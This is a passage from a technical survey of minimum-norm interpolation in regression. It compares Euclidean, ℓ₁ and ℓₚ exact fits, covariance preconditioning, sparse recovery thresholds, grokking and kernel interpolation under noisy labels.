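| Lowest-variance interpolator | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| Best response-linear interpolator, w_O | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| Best possible interpolator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Bayes-optimal ridge | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
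| Null predictor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, w_O is about forty times better than the minimum-norm interpolator but still much worse than the null predictor. Oravkin and Rebeschini ran their simulation at this noise level, with 3,000 examples. The last column gives a stronger reason to choose the exact fit carefully, because the minimum-norm interpolator is no better there than the null predictor, while w_O nearly matches ridge regression.

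The lowest-variance rule can also fail, as happens when the weak variance stays at 1 and the strong variance grows. With a strong variance of 10,000 and r² = σ² = 1, the rule has an excess risk of about 2,500, compared with 100 for the minimum-norm interpolator. The lowest-variance rule and w_O are limits of the same algorithm from different starting points, so the starting point alone can make an arbitrarily large difference.

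### Estimating the covariance from the training data

A learner rarely knows Σ, and the obvious estimate doesn't help. If the preconditioner is (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹, where XᵀX/n is the sample covariance and λ is any positive number, every step is still a linear combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, as it would without a preconditioner. The same happens with the popular Ledoit–Wolf estimate, which shrinks the sample covariance towards a multiple of the identity.

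Oravkin and Rebeschini instead used the Graphical Lasso, which estimates a covariance whose inverse has few non-zero entries. They chose the signal-to-noise ratio by testing each candidate on a random tenth of the data and repeating this ten times. They assumed a prior equally wide in all directions in their formula for w₀. The resulting rule uses only the training data, and its error was almost identical to that of w_O computed with the true covariance and noise level.

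It did equally well when the correlation between features halved with each step of distance between them, and when the features were uncorrelated and their variances followed an exponential distribution. Replacing the true prior covariance with the identity also made little difference, even when the prior was widest in the directions where the features varied least.

All of these covariance matrices have the sparse structure that the Graphical Lasso assumes, and Oravkin and Rebeschini warn that the method may do worse on dense ones. A learner with plenty of unlabelled inputs could use them to estimate Σ without assuming sparsity.

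### The best norm to fix in advance

Varma and Hassibi ask which function of the weights a learner should minimise if it must choose before seeing the labels. They allow any separable convex potential, which is a sum of one convex function per weight, and each function may depend on the variance of its feature. This class includes norms such as ℓ₁ that no preconditioner can reproduce, but it excludes w_O, whose starting point depends on the labels.

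For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, they prove that in the large-sample limit every such rule has an excess risk of at least

σ²/(γ − 1) + (1 − 1/γ)/I(B).

Here B is a single true weight, rescaled to have variance r², and I(B) is its Fisher information, the average of (p′/p)², where p is the density of B.

The first term is the error from fitting the noise, which is the same for the best possible interpolator. For a Gaussian prior, 1/I(B) equals r², and the second term is the Bayes-optimal error without noise. The bound then equals the minimum-norm interpolator's risk, so no other potential in the class can achieve a lower risk.

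For any other prior, 1/I(B) is smaller than r² and the bound is not tight, so the second term is not exactly a Bayes risk. Varma and Hassibi also give a sharper bound, but computing it requires solving an equation numerically. They construct a potential that attains this bound under a condition on the prior's shape, which can hold even for sparse and sign-valued weights.

When the variances are unequal, the Euclidean norm is no longer optimal in general, even for a Gaussian prior. With δ = n/d and r² = 1, the best potential for weights β is

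βᵀΣ^½(σ²/(1 − δ)·I + Σ)⁻¹Σ^½β.

For a feature with variance λ, the potential multiplies the squared weight by λ/(λ + σ²/(1 − δ)). If all variances are equal, every weight gets the same multiplier, and if there is no noise, every multiplier is 1. In either case, minimising the potential is the same as minimising the Euclidean norm. If the noise is large or n is close to d, the multipliers are nearly proportional to λ, and the potential approaches that of the lowest-variance rule.

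Gradient descent from zero minimises this potential if its preconditioner is I + σ²/(1 − δ)·Σ⁻¹. For this prior, the preconditioner is a weighted sum of the lowest-bias and lowest-variance preconditioners of Amari and colleagues, and more noise shifts the weight towards the lowest-variance one.

In one of Varma and Hassibi's simulations, 30% of the features are strong, with variance 4, and 70% are weak, with variance 0.1. With twice as many features as examples, σ²/(1 − δ) is 0.18 for σ = 0.3 and 0.98 for σ = 0.7. The multipliers for strong and weak features are 0.96 and 0.36 at σ = 0.3, and 0.80 and 0.09 at σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.7, the penalty for a given squared weight is therefore almost nine times as large on a strong feature as on a weak one.

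| Predictor | Excess risk, σ = 0.3 | Excess risk, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| Lowest-variance interpolator | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Minimiser of the best potential | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Bayes-optimal ridge | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Null predictor | 1.27 | 1.27 |

At the lower noise level, knowing the variances hardly helps. At the higher level, knowing them reduces the error of the exact fit by a quarter, but dropping the requirement to fit exactly reduces the error by much more.

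In the earlier example with exactly n strong features, fixing the potential in advance increases the excess risk only slightly. For ρ = 0.0001 and σ² = 1, the excess risk is 1.22 with the best potential and 1.21 with w_O.

### The worst-case defence of the smallest fit

A worst-case argument appears to support the minimum-norm interpolator for any covariance. Oravkin and Rebeschini cite an earlier theorem as showing that this interpolator is minimax optimal over all true weights and all noise of bounded variance, meaning that its largest expected error across these cases is as small as possible.

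The theorem is informative only when there are at least as many examples as weights, and then the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares. With fewer examples, the true weights can be arbitrarily large in directions the data do not determine. Every rule then has infinite worst-case error, so the minimum-norm interpolator is minimax optimal only because every rule is.

The comparison becomes meaningful again if we limit the length of the true weights. If the labels are also noise-free, the earlier optimal-recovery argument works for any Σ used to measure error, so the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest worst-case excess risk even when the features are correlated.

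This guarantee is compatible with the examples above because it concerns labels without noise, whereas almost all of the minimum-norm interpolator's extra error in those examples comes from noise. The interpolator's bias is the lowest that any response-linear exact fit can have under a prior equally wide in all directions. The criteria also differ, since w_O minimises the average error under a prior, which need not protect against the worst-case truth.

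### When good prediction requires fitting the noise

Fitting noise is not always a burden, although the tables so far may suggest that it is. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) study how much training error a learner can leave and still predict optimally. They first assume features of equal variance, more weights than examples and a prior equally wide in all directions, with r² = 1.

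The Bayes-optimal ridge predictor leaves an average squared training error of about

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ)

when the noise is small. The true weights have a training error of σ², so the optimal predictor fits the training labels far more closely than the truth does. With γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, its training error is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance.

When there are more weights than examples, the signal could account for almost any set of labels. In this example, the signal contributes a variance of 1 to each label and the noise only 0.01. Leaving a residual as large as the noise would also discard real signal.

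Cheng and colleagues prove that once the training error exceeds a constant times σ⁴, the error on new data rises at least in proportion to it. When the prior and the noise are Gaussian, this holds for every estimator with finite average squared length, not only for response-linear ones.

Fitting the training data exactly adds very little excess risk here. The minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk exceeds the optimum by about σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³), which is small for low noise unless γ is close to 1. In the example, the excess risk is 0.5096 for the optimal ridge predictor and 0.5100 for the minimum-norm interpolator. A ridge penalty nine times the optimal one raises the training error to the noise level and gives an excess risk of 0.521.

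Exactly optimal prediction in this model requires memorisation, but a learner that avoids it in the best way can predict almost as well. The formulas of Cheng and colleagues imply that the best rule with a training error of ε² has an excess risk at most ε²/(1 + √γ)² above the optimum. In the example, this bound is 0.0017 when the training error equals the noise level.

Cheng and colleagues extend the result to unequal variances, with constants that get worse as the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest grows. The prior also matters. The previous section's problem had 1,000 examples, ten strong features and 100,000 weak ones. If the learner knows that only the strong features affect the labels, and its prior on their weights is wide, the best predictor is close to least squares on those ten features. Its training error is about 0.99σ², so it hardly fits the noise.

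## Sparse signals and the choice of norm

Suppose that only a few of the true weights are nonzero and the learner does not know which ones. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, minimizing the Euclidean norm does not help find the nonzero weights. The usual alternative is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Without noise, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is often the true weight vector. With noisy labels, favoring few nonzero weights becomes a weakness, because those few weights must also fit the noise.

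### Exact recovery without noise

With training inputs (5, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 5) and true weights (0, 1, 0), the labels are 4 and 3. Every exact fit has the form (4t, 1 − 5t, 3t) for some number t. The minimum-norm interpolator is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), at t = 0.1, which spreads the single nonzero weight over all three features. Its excess risk is 0.5, compared with 1 for the null predictor. The ℓ₁ norm of a fit is 7|t| + |1 − 5t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the minimum-ℓ₁ fit recovers the true weights exactly.

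This works because the features all have the same length as the label vector. On the two examples, the three features take the values (5, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 5), and the labels are (4, 3), so all four vectors have length 5. To fit the labels, the absolute weights on the features must therefore sum to at least 1. They sum to exactly 1 only when all the weight is on the second feature, which points in the same direction as the label vector.

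Minimum-ℓ₁ interpolation fails when too many of the true weights are nonzero. If the true weights are (1, 0, 1), both labels are 5 and the minimum-ℓ₁ fit is (0, 1.25, 0.25). Its excess risk is 3.1, compared with 0.98 for the minimum-norm interpolator and 2 for the null predictor.

For Gaussian features in high dimensions there is a sharp threshold, which Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, restate. If a fraction ρ of the weights is nonzero, recovery requires n/d to be at least

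min over α ≥ 0 of ρ(1 + α²) + (1 − ρ)E[(|G| − α)₊²],

where G is a standard Gaussian and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. With 1,000 weights, recovering 20 nonzero ones takes about 104 examples, and recovering 300 takes about 650. From 104 examples the minimum-norm interpolator would remove only a tenth of the null predictor's error. Trying every possible set of nonzero weights would need just 21 examples for the first problem, but the ℓ₁ fit is far quicker to compute.

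### The most probable weights are not the best guess

Without noise, the minimum-ℓ₁ fit is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, which gives a weight vector w a probability density proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖₁). The posterior density has the same form along the set of exact fits, so it is highest where the ℓ₁ norm is smallest. However, the best estimate for squared error is the posterior mean, which generally differs from the mode. The Bayesian argument that made the Euclidean solution optimal therefore does not apply to the minimum-ℓ₁ fit.

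The earlier proof that the mean was ŵ used a reflection that swaps ŵ + v and ŵ − v. This reflection preserves Euclidean length but not the ℓ₁ norm. In the example, it swaps the truth (0, 1, 0), whose ℓ₁ norm is 1, with (0.8, 0, 0.6), whose ℓ₁ norm is 1.4. For λ = 1, the truth is about 1.5 times as probable as its reflection, so the posterior is not symmetric about ŵ, and its mean lies between ŵ and the posterior's highest point.

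The table gives the expected excess risk for this prior and these labels, assuming the truth is drawn from the posterior and the test inputs have uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance.

| Guess | Weights | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | (0.32, 0.60, 0.24) | 1.00 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.02 |
| Minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator | (0, 1, 0) | 1.32 |
| One posterior sample | random | 2.00 |

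The Euclidean solution is almost optimal here, even though the prior was built from the ℓ₁ norm. *Finite sample posterior concentration in high-dimensional regression* (2012) notes that the most probable point is optimal only for a loss that is zero when the guess is exactly right and one otherwise.

The same gap appears with noisy labels. The Lasso, with its ℓ₁ penalty, gives the most probable weights under a Laplace prior, but Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, call the full posterior "a useless object". This is because a Laplace prior doesn't really describe sparse weights, since it gives zero probability to a weight of exactly zero. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) notes that samples from its posterior are not sparse either.

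*Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) quantifies the problem for a model with one noisy observation of each of n weights. If all the true weights are zero, the posterior's squared distance from them is at least of order n/λ², while the best achievable order is log n. With 10,000 weights, the Lasso typically uses a λ of about 6, so n/λ² is about 270, while log n is about 9. Raising λ to about 33 would reduce n/λ² to about 9, but it would also shrink the estimates of the nonzero weights.

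Castillo and colleagues use a different prior, which first selects the nonzero weights and then draws their values. They prove that its posterior concentrates around a sparse truth at the optimal rate if the features are not too strongly correlated. In the small example, the posterior under such a prior puts all its probability on (0, 1, 0), because a truth with two or three random nonzero weights would almost never produce labels exactly parallel to one feature. The posterior mean therefore equals the truth as well. This posterior is hard to compute, however, because the number of possible sets of nonzero weights grows exponentially with the dimension.

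### Where the ℓ₁ fit stores noise

Suppose the true weights are all zero, and the only training example has d Gaussian features and a label that is pure noise of size σ. The fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm puts all its weight on the largest feature, whose size is about √(2 log d), so its excess risk is about σ²/(2 log d). The fit with the smallest Euclidean norm spreads the noise over every feature, and its excess risk is about σ²/d. With 20,000 features, the two risks are about 0.05σ² and 0.00005σ².

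With n examples, the minimum-ℓ₁ fit has at most n nonzero weights. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that its excess risk is

σ²/log(d/n)

up to a relative error of order 1/√log(d/n). They assume uncorrelated Gaussian features of equal variance, Gaussian noise, and a truth with somewhat fewer than n nonzero weights. The number of features must grow a little faster than n but much more slowly than exponentially. The truth doesn't appear in the formula, because the cost of fitting the noise dominates everything else.

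Their proof shows that fitting the noise requires an ℓ₁ norm of about σ√(n/(2 log(d/n))). If this total were split equally among n weights, their squares would sum to σ²/(2 log(d/n)). The actual weights are unequal, which doubles the sum.

The result disproved a conjecture that overfitting with the ℓ₁ norm could not be benign in this setting, but the error falls very slowly. If d = n², the error is about 0.14σ² for a thousand examples and 0.07σ² for a million. When only one true weight is nonzero, the Lasso's error is of order σ²(log d)/n, which is about 0.01σ² for a thousand examples.

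Wang and colleagues simulated 400 examples with 20,000 features, where the true weight vector had a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. The ℓ₁ errors followed the formula. The table compares the error from this formula with the Euclidean error from the earlier one.

| Noise variance σ² | Minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator | Minimum-norm interpolator | Null predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1 |
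| 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1 |

The noise hardly affects the Euclidean solution, but that solution captures almost none of the signal. Here the ℓ₁ fit is better at every noise level where the signal is still worth learning.

The order can reverse when the features have unequal variances. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, prove a lower bound on the error of every rule whose exact fits have few nonzero weights. In problems where Euclidean overfitting is benign and the truth is sparse, the ℓ₁ error can fall no faster than 1/log² d, exponentially more slowly than the Euclidean error, so a sparse truth is not enough to justify a sparse exact fit.

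The minimum-ℓ₁ fit compares better with regularised methods when the label errors are worst-case rather than random. *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (2020) shows that, for Gaussian features with well-behaved covariance, it is as good as any regularised method, up to constants, when an adversary may choose the errors. The adversary can choose errors Xu for some sparse vector u, which makes the labels identical to those of a different sparse truth, w⋆ + u. No algorithm can detect this, so an error of order σ² is unavoidable. Random noise almost never looks like a sparse signal, and a method that doesn't have to fit the noise can average most of it away.

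### Norms between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂

The ℓₚ norm, (Σ|wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p between 1 and 2 is a compromise between the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) show that a p slightly above 1 can do much better than either p = 1 or p = 2.

They assume Gaussian features of equal variance, a fixed noise level and a truth with one nonzero weight. If d = n^β and p is fixed between 1 and 2, the excess risk is, up to logarithms, the larger of two terms:

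n^−(p − 2β(p − 1)) and n^−(β − 1).

The first term is the error in the signal, and it shrinks faster when p is closer to 1. The second comes from fitting the noise, and its order, n/d, is the smallest possible for an exact fit. If d = n², the rate is n^−0.4 for p = 1.2 and n^−0.7 for p = 1.1, and it approaches 1/n as p approaches 1, but for p of 4/3 or more the bound does not fall as n grows. If d = n^1.5, p = 1.1 is already enough to give n^−0.5, the best possible rate for an exact fit.

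At p = 1, the rate drops back to 1/log n. The formulas omit a constant in the noise term that can grow exponentially in p/(p − 1), which is 11 for p = 1.1, so a smaller p helps only once there are enough features. The proof also requires p to exceed 1 by a margin that shrinks like 1/log log d. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on which p to use for problems of realistic size.

Simulations support the trade-off at sizes the theorem may not cover. With 100 examples and 5,000 features, the best p was 1 without noise and was strictly between 1 and 2 when the noise variance was 1. The best p was roughly where the squared bias and the variance were equal. Donhauser and colleagues nevertheless recommend regularised methods over exact fits for noisy data.

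Donhauser and colleagues also tested kernels that correspond to very wide convolutional networks, on a two-class handwritten-digit task with 500 training images. With clean labels, the error rose steadily with depth, and with added label noise a medium depth was best. This resembles the linear result if greater depth weakens the network's bias toward the right structure. The evidence is indirect, though, because they infer that weakening from the error curve.

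### A second peak in the error

When n and d grow in proportion, the Euclidean error has one peak, at γ = 1. Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, find that the ℓ₁ error can rise twice. One of their simulations uses 100 examples, with 1% of the weights nonzero and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. As the number of features grows, the error peaks at γ = 1, falls, rises again and then falls towards the null predictor's error.

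They prove this shape for Gaussian features and noise when the fraction of nonzero weights is fixed and small enough. For any fixed fraction, the error falls just above γ = 1 and falls again once γ is large. In that second fall, the error approaches the null predictor's error from above, so a minimum-ℓ₁ fit with very many features is always slightly worse than predicting zero.

The noise-free threshold may explain the second rise. With 1% nonzero weights, ℓ₁ recovery needs n/d of at least about 0.06, so it fails above about γ = 16. Beyond that point the fit can no longer recover the signal, and the signal's contribution to the labels acts like extra noise. The ℓ₁ norm needed to fit that noise falls as features are added, but only at the logarithmic rate above.

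### Sparse and sign-valued weights at two noise levels

Varma and Hassibi compare several norms on features of equal variance. In one problem, each weight is Gaussian with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise. In the other, each weight is +1 or −1, which suits the max-norm because all the true weights have the same size. Both problems have a signal variance of 1, so the null predictor's excess risk is 1. Their equations give the following limiting excess risks at γ = 2.

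| True weights | Noise σ | Norm that suits the structure | Euclidean norm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3-sparse | 0.3 | 0.49 (ℓ₁) | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.3-sparse | 0.7 | 1.26 (ℓ₁) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ±1 | 0.3 | 0.63 (ℓ∞) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| ±1 | 0.7 | 1.37 (ℓ∞) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The lower bound applies to every separable convex potential, the class described in the previous section. The norm that matches the structure performs best only in the first row. At σ = 0.7 it is worse than the null predictor in both problems. The Euclidean norm is close to the bound, but at this noise level and γ even the bound is barely below the null predictor's error.

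Varma and Hassibi also plot the best potentials. For sparse weights, the best potential looks like the ℓ₁ norm with its sharp corner at zero rounded off, and for sign-valued weights it is flat near zero and climbs steeply around 1. As the noise grows, the potential for sparse weights approaches the squared Euclidean norm. Rounding the corner, like raising p slightly above 1, removes the pressure to set weights exactly to zero.

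### The geometry behind these rates

Most of the proofs so far rely on a comparison theorem that holds only for Gaussian features. Several papers from 2026 use geometric arguments instead and find that the Gaussian assumption matters far more for ℓ₁ than for other norms.

Kur and Pathak derive the ℓ₁ rate from the shape of a polytope. Each feature's values on the n training examples form a point in n dimensions, and the polytope is the smallest convex body that contains all these points and their negatives. The minimum ℓ₁ norm of a fit is the factor by which the polytope must be scaled to reach the label vector. For Gaussian features of equal variance, the polytope is nearly a ball, so the minimum norm depends almost entirely on the label vector's Euclidean length. From this, they recover the error σ²/log(d/n) when the true signal is sparse. They also bound how much the fit shrinks the true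 signal for a wider class of norms, whose unit balls are suitably balanced across directions.

With other features, the body can have a different shape. If features take only the values +1 and −1 and there are two examples, the points are (±1, ±1) and the body is a square. The minimum norm needed to fit the labels (a, b) is then max(|a|, |b|) rather than a multiple of √(a² + b²).

Barzilai and Shamir construct a counterexample with one strong feature, which takes values ±1, and exponentially many weak features, which take values ±s and include every pattern of signs. The minimum-ℓ₁ fit then chooses the strong feature's weight mainly to make the largest residual small, so a few extreme noise values can pull that weight far from its true value. For a suitable noise distribution with light tails, the excess risk is at least (σ²/9) log n with probability at least one fifth. Overfitting is therefore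 catastrophic in this example, although it is benign for Gaussian features with the same variances.

The construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, which is over 40 million for 20 examples. Wang and colleagues had simulated ±1 features with 400 examples and far fewer features than the construction requires, and the errors followed the Gaussian formula. The two findings are compatible, but the number of features at which the behaviour changes is not known.

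For every p above 1, including the max-norm, Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting does not depend on Gaussian features. They assume independent coordinates with light tails, a truth confined to a small set S of strong features, and a set N of weak features with equal variance s². With 1/p + 1/q = 1, it is enough that S has far fewer than n features and that

s²|N|^(2/q)·|S|^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ |N|^min(2/q, 1).

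The left inequality stops the weak features from taking over the signal, and the right one ensures there are enough weak features to spread the noise across. Whether the condition holds depends heavily on p. Take the problem from the section on noisy labels, with 1,000 examples, ten strong features and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001. For the Euclidean norm, the condition is 10 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 100,000, which holds comfortably. For the max-norm, which Adam sometimes favours, the left side is a million, so the theorem gives no guarantee. For p = 1.1, the right inequality would require far more than 10¹⁶ weak features.

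Kur and Bizeul (2026), in the part of the same series subtitled *The Role of 2-Uniform Convexity*, identify a property that separates ℓ₁ from the other norms. A norm is 2-uniformly convex with constant t > 0 if, for all f and g,

‖(f + g)/2‖² + t‖(f − g)/2‖² ≤ (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2.

The inequality means that averaging two different fits of equal norm always gives a fit with a noticeably smaller norm. The Euclidean norm satisfies it with t = 1, and the ℓₚ norm with p between 1 and 2 satisfies it with t of order p − 1. The ℓ₁ norm does not satisfy it, since (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint all have norm 1.

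Kur and Bizeul show that this property limits the part of the error that comes from misrepresenting the truth, in both linear and nonlinear models. They assume that the truth has a norm of order one and that pure noise is harder to fit than the truth. For ℓₚ norms, they prove matching upper and lower bounds when the features are independent, symmetric and light-tailed with equal variance, and the truth has a bounded number of nonzero weights. These bounds extend the result of Donhauser and colleagues beyond Gaussian features and to values of p closer to 1, within a constant times 1/log d of it.

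*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* covers every finite q above 1 and does not require the true signal to be sparse. It splits the features into a part that estimates the signal and a part that absorbs the noise, and bounds the error from each separately. The analysis of the noise part uses a classical theorem that random low-dimensional slices of many high-dimensional bodies are almost round. The bounds hold under any of three conditions on the features, one of which requires only mild limits on extreme values. Because they are upper bounds, they give sufficient conditions for benign overfitting but do not show where it must fail.

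### Norms and delayed generalisation

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data badly until much later, when its test error suddenly falls. Kur and colleagues ask how much the choice of norm could contribute to this. They minimise the training error ‖y − Xb‖₂ plus a multiple of a norm of b, and gradually reduce the multiple. Below a critical value, the solution is exactly the minimum-norm interpolator.

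Their most extreme result concerns noise-free labels, Gaussian features and d much larger than n. The truth has k weights of ±1, with k just below n/(2 log(d/n)), about the most that ℓ₁ can recover. They then define a hybrid norm that splits a weight vector b into u + v and charges

‖u‖₁ + (d/κ)·‖v‖∞/√(π log(d/n)),

using whichever split is cheapest. A larger κ makes dense vectors cheaper. The sparse truth costs k, and the cheapest dense fit costs about k/κ. If κ is below 1, the learner therefore recovers the truth exactly. If κ is above 1, it chooses a fit with tiny weights on every feature, whose error on new data equals the null predictor's. In both cases the training error is zero in the limit, so an arbitrarily small change in the norm takes the learner from perfect prediction to none.

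When n and d grow in proportion, the transition is less abrupt. Kur and colleagues measure how much the test error falls per unit of training error removed, just before the fit becomes exact. If the truth is sparse enough and n/d is small, this ratio is positive for exponents strictly between 1 and 2. It grows as the exponent approaches 1 or the truth becomes sparser, even with noisy labels. For ℓ₁ with noise-free labels and exactly the critical number of examples, the ratio is infinite.

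With noisy labels, the last step to an exact fit raises the test error for the ℓ₁ norm, reversing the noiseless result. For the Euclidean norm, the last step also raises the error when there is noise, but has no first-order effect without it. If the true weights are Gaussian, and so have no structure to find, the last step raises the error for every norm exponent from 1 up to 2. The last step therefore lowers the error only if the norm suits the true weights and, for ℓ₁, only if the labels are also free of noise.

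Kur and colleagues tested these predictions on diagonal linear networks, in which each weight is a difference of two products. Gradient descent favours fits with a small ℓ₁ norm when the starting weights are small, and fits with a small Euclidean norm when they are large. With 2,000 examples and 10,000 weights, smaller starting weights and sparser true signals gave larger late improvements, as the theory predicts.

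Transformers trained on modular arithmetic also improved more at the end when their outputs had a smaller initial scale. This is weaker evidence, because it is unclear in which representation modular arithmetic is sparse or which norm training favours. The theory compares solutions at different penalties but does not predict how many training steps separate them, so it explains the size of a late improvement better than its delay.

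## Smooth functions in few dimensions, where noise defeats the smallest solution

Many learning problems have only a few input variables, such as predicting temperature from place and time. The natural norm for these problems measures roughness, so the minimum-norm interpolator is the smoothest function that passes through the data. Without noise, it approaches the true function as the data become dense, provided that function is smooth. With noisy labels and a fixed number of input variables, its excess risk usually stays above a positive constant, however many examples the learner has.

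### A norm for functions

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. In *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, Bernstein (2023) uses a kernel to build functions as weighted sums, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ). The squared norm of such a function is αᵀKα, where K is the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). These sums and their limits make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

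The kernel min(x, x′) on the interval from 0 to 1 defines a space of functions that are zero at x = 0, with squared norm equal to the integral of the squared slope, ∫f′(x)²dx. If the label is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 1, the minimum-norm interpolator rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0. Its slope is 2 and then −2, so its squared norm is 4. Any other function in the space that fits both labels has a larger squared norm.

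For any kernel with an invertible K, the minimum-norm interpolator is

f̂(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y,

where k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs. In the example K⁻¹y = (4, −2), so f̂(x) = 4 min(x, 0.5) − 2 min(x, 1), which gives 0.5 at x = 0.25. Bernstein's proof is the Pythagorean argument from the linear case. With the kernel xᵀx′, the formula reduces to xᵀŵ.

The same formula appears in Bayesian statistics. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that makes the values at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. Here the mean is zero and the covariance is K. With the kernel min(x, x′), draws from this prior are paths of Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps. Given noise-free training data, the value at a new input x is Gaussian with mean k(x, X)K⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x).

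The posterior mean is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator. If the truth is a draw from the process, no other prediction has a lower expected squared error than f̂ at any input, and that error equals the posterior variance. The variance is 0.125 at x = 0.25 in the example, and with n evenly spaced examples it averages 1/(6n) over the interval.

### Truths with infinite norm

A draw from a Gaussian process usually has an infinite norm. The squared norm of the smallest fit is yᵀK⁻¹y, and when the labels have covariance K, its average is the trace of KK⁻¹, which is n. The true function also passes through the data, so its norm is at least that of the smallest fit for every n and has no finite bound. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) uses the same trace to derive the result from a theorem of Driscoll.

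*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) states the general result that if a kernel's space has infinitely many dimensions, draws from its Gaussian process fall outside that space with probability one. The draws are rougher than the functions in the space and belong to a larger space. *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) extends Driscoll's theorem to spaces whose norm does not come from an inner product.

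A finite version of this appeared in linear regression, where the true weights were on average longer than the minimum-norm weights that fit the data. Letting d go to infinity gives the kernel case.

The rule is Bayes-optimal here for true functions whose norm is infinite, so a small norm cannot be the reason it is optimal. The worst-case guarantee from optimal recovery supports the same fit but assumes a finite norm, so with probability one it does not apply to a function drawn from the process.

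### How fast the noise-free error falls

The error also falls faster with n when the true function has finite norm. With the kernel min(x, x′) and n evenly spaced examples, the average squared error is at most ‖f‖²/(πn)² for a true function f of finite norm. For Brownian paths, the expected error falls only as 1/(6n).

Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, derive rates for a norm that suits neural networks with one hidden layer. The norm applies to functions on the unit ball in d dimensions built from units of the form max(0, ξ·x − t)ˢ, where ξ has length one. A function's norm is the smallest weighted sum of absolute output coefficients among all the ways to build it from these units, with lower weights on units that are active only near the edge of the ball. This norm does not come from an inner product, so the minimum-norm interpolator has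 no formula like k(x, X)K⁻¹y, but there is always at least one that uses at most n units.

Let h be the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest training input. Li and colleagues prove that, once h is small enough, the root-mean-square error is at most a constant times

h^((2s+1)/4)‖f‖.

For ordinary ReLU units, s = 1 and the rate is h^¾. If the n training inputs are well spread, h is of order n^(−1/d), so the squared error falls as n^(−3/(2d)). That is n^−0.5 in three dimensions but only n^−0.15 in ten. In ten dimensions, halving the bound on the squared error therefore takes about a hundred times as much data.

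No other rule could improve this worst-case rate. For training inputs that keep a distance proportional to h from the boundary, Li and colleagues construct functions of norm one that are zero at every training input but have a root-mean-square size of order h^((2s+1)/4). Such a function gives the same training data as the zero function, so no learner can distinguish the two. The limit comes from the number of examples rather than the size of the network. In ten dimensions, a ReLU network with n units can approximate any function of norm one to within order n^−0.65, but n examples determine the function only to within order n^−0.075.

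Conversely, they show that if the error falls fast enough, the true function has a finite norm. This result requires conditions on how many units successive fits use and how far those units are from being redundant.

### Three kinds of overfitting

When the labels are noisy, the minimum-norm fit with the kernel min(x, x′) still joins neighbouring labels by straight lines. At a fraction t of the way from one training input to the next, the noise in the fit is (1 − t)ξᵢ + tξᵢ₊₁, which has variance σ²((1 − t)² + t²). Averaged over t, this variance is 2σ²/3. More data makes the fit zigzag over shorter distances but does not reduce the average variance.

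| Source of the labels | Squared norm of the fit | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| a function f of finite norm | at most ‖f‖² | at most ‖f‖²/(πn)² |
| a draw from the Gaussian process | about n | about 1/(6n) |
| a function of finite norm plus noise | about 2σ²n² | about 2σ²/3 |

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learners by the limit of their excess risk as n grows on a fixed task. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, tempered if it approaches a positive constant, as it does for the zigzag, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity.

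For kernels, the class depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the kernel's uncorrelated features over the input distribution. The conditions below apply only to exact fits. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign for any of these kernels.

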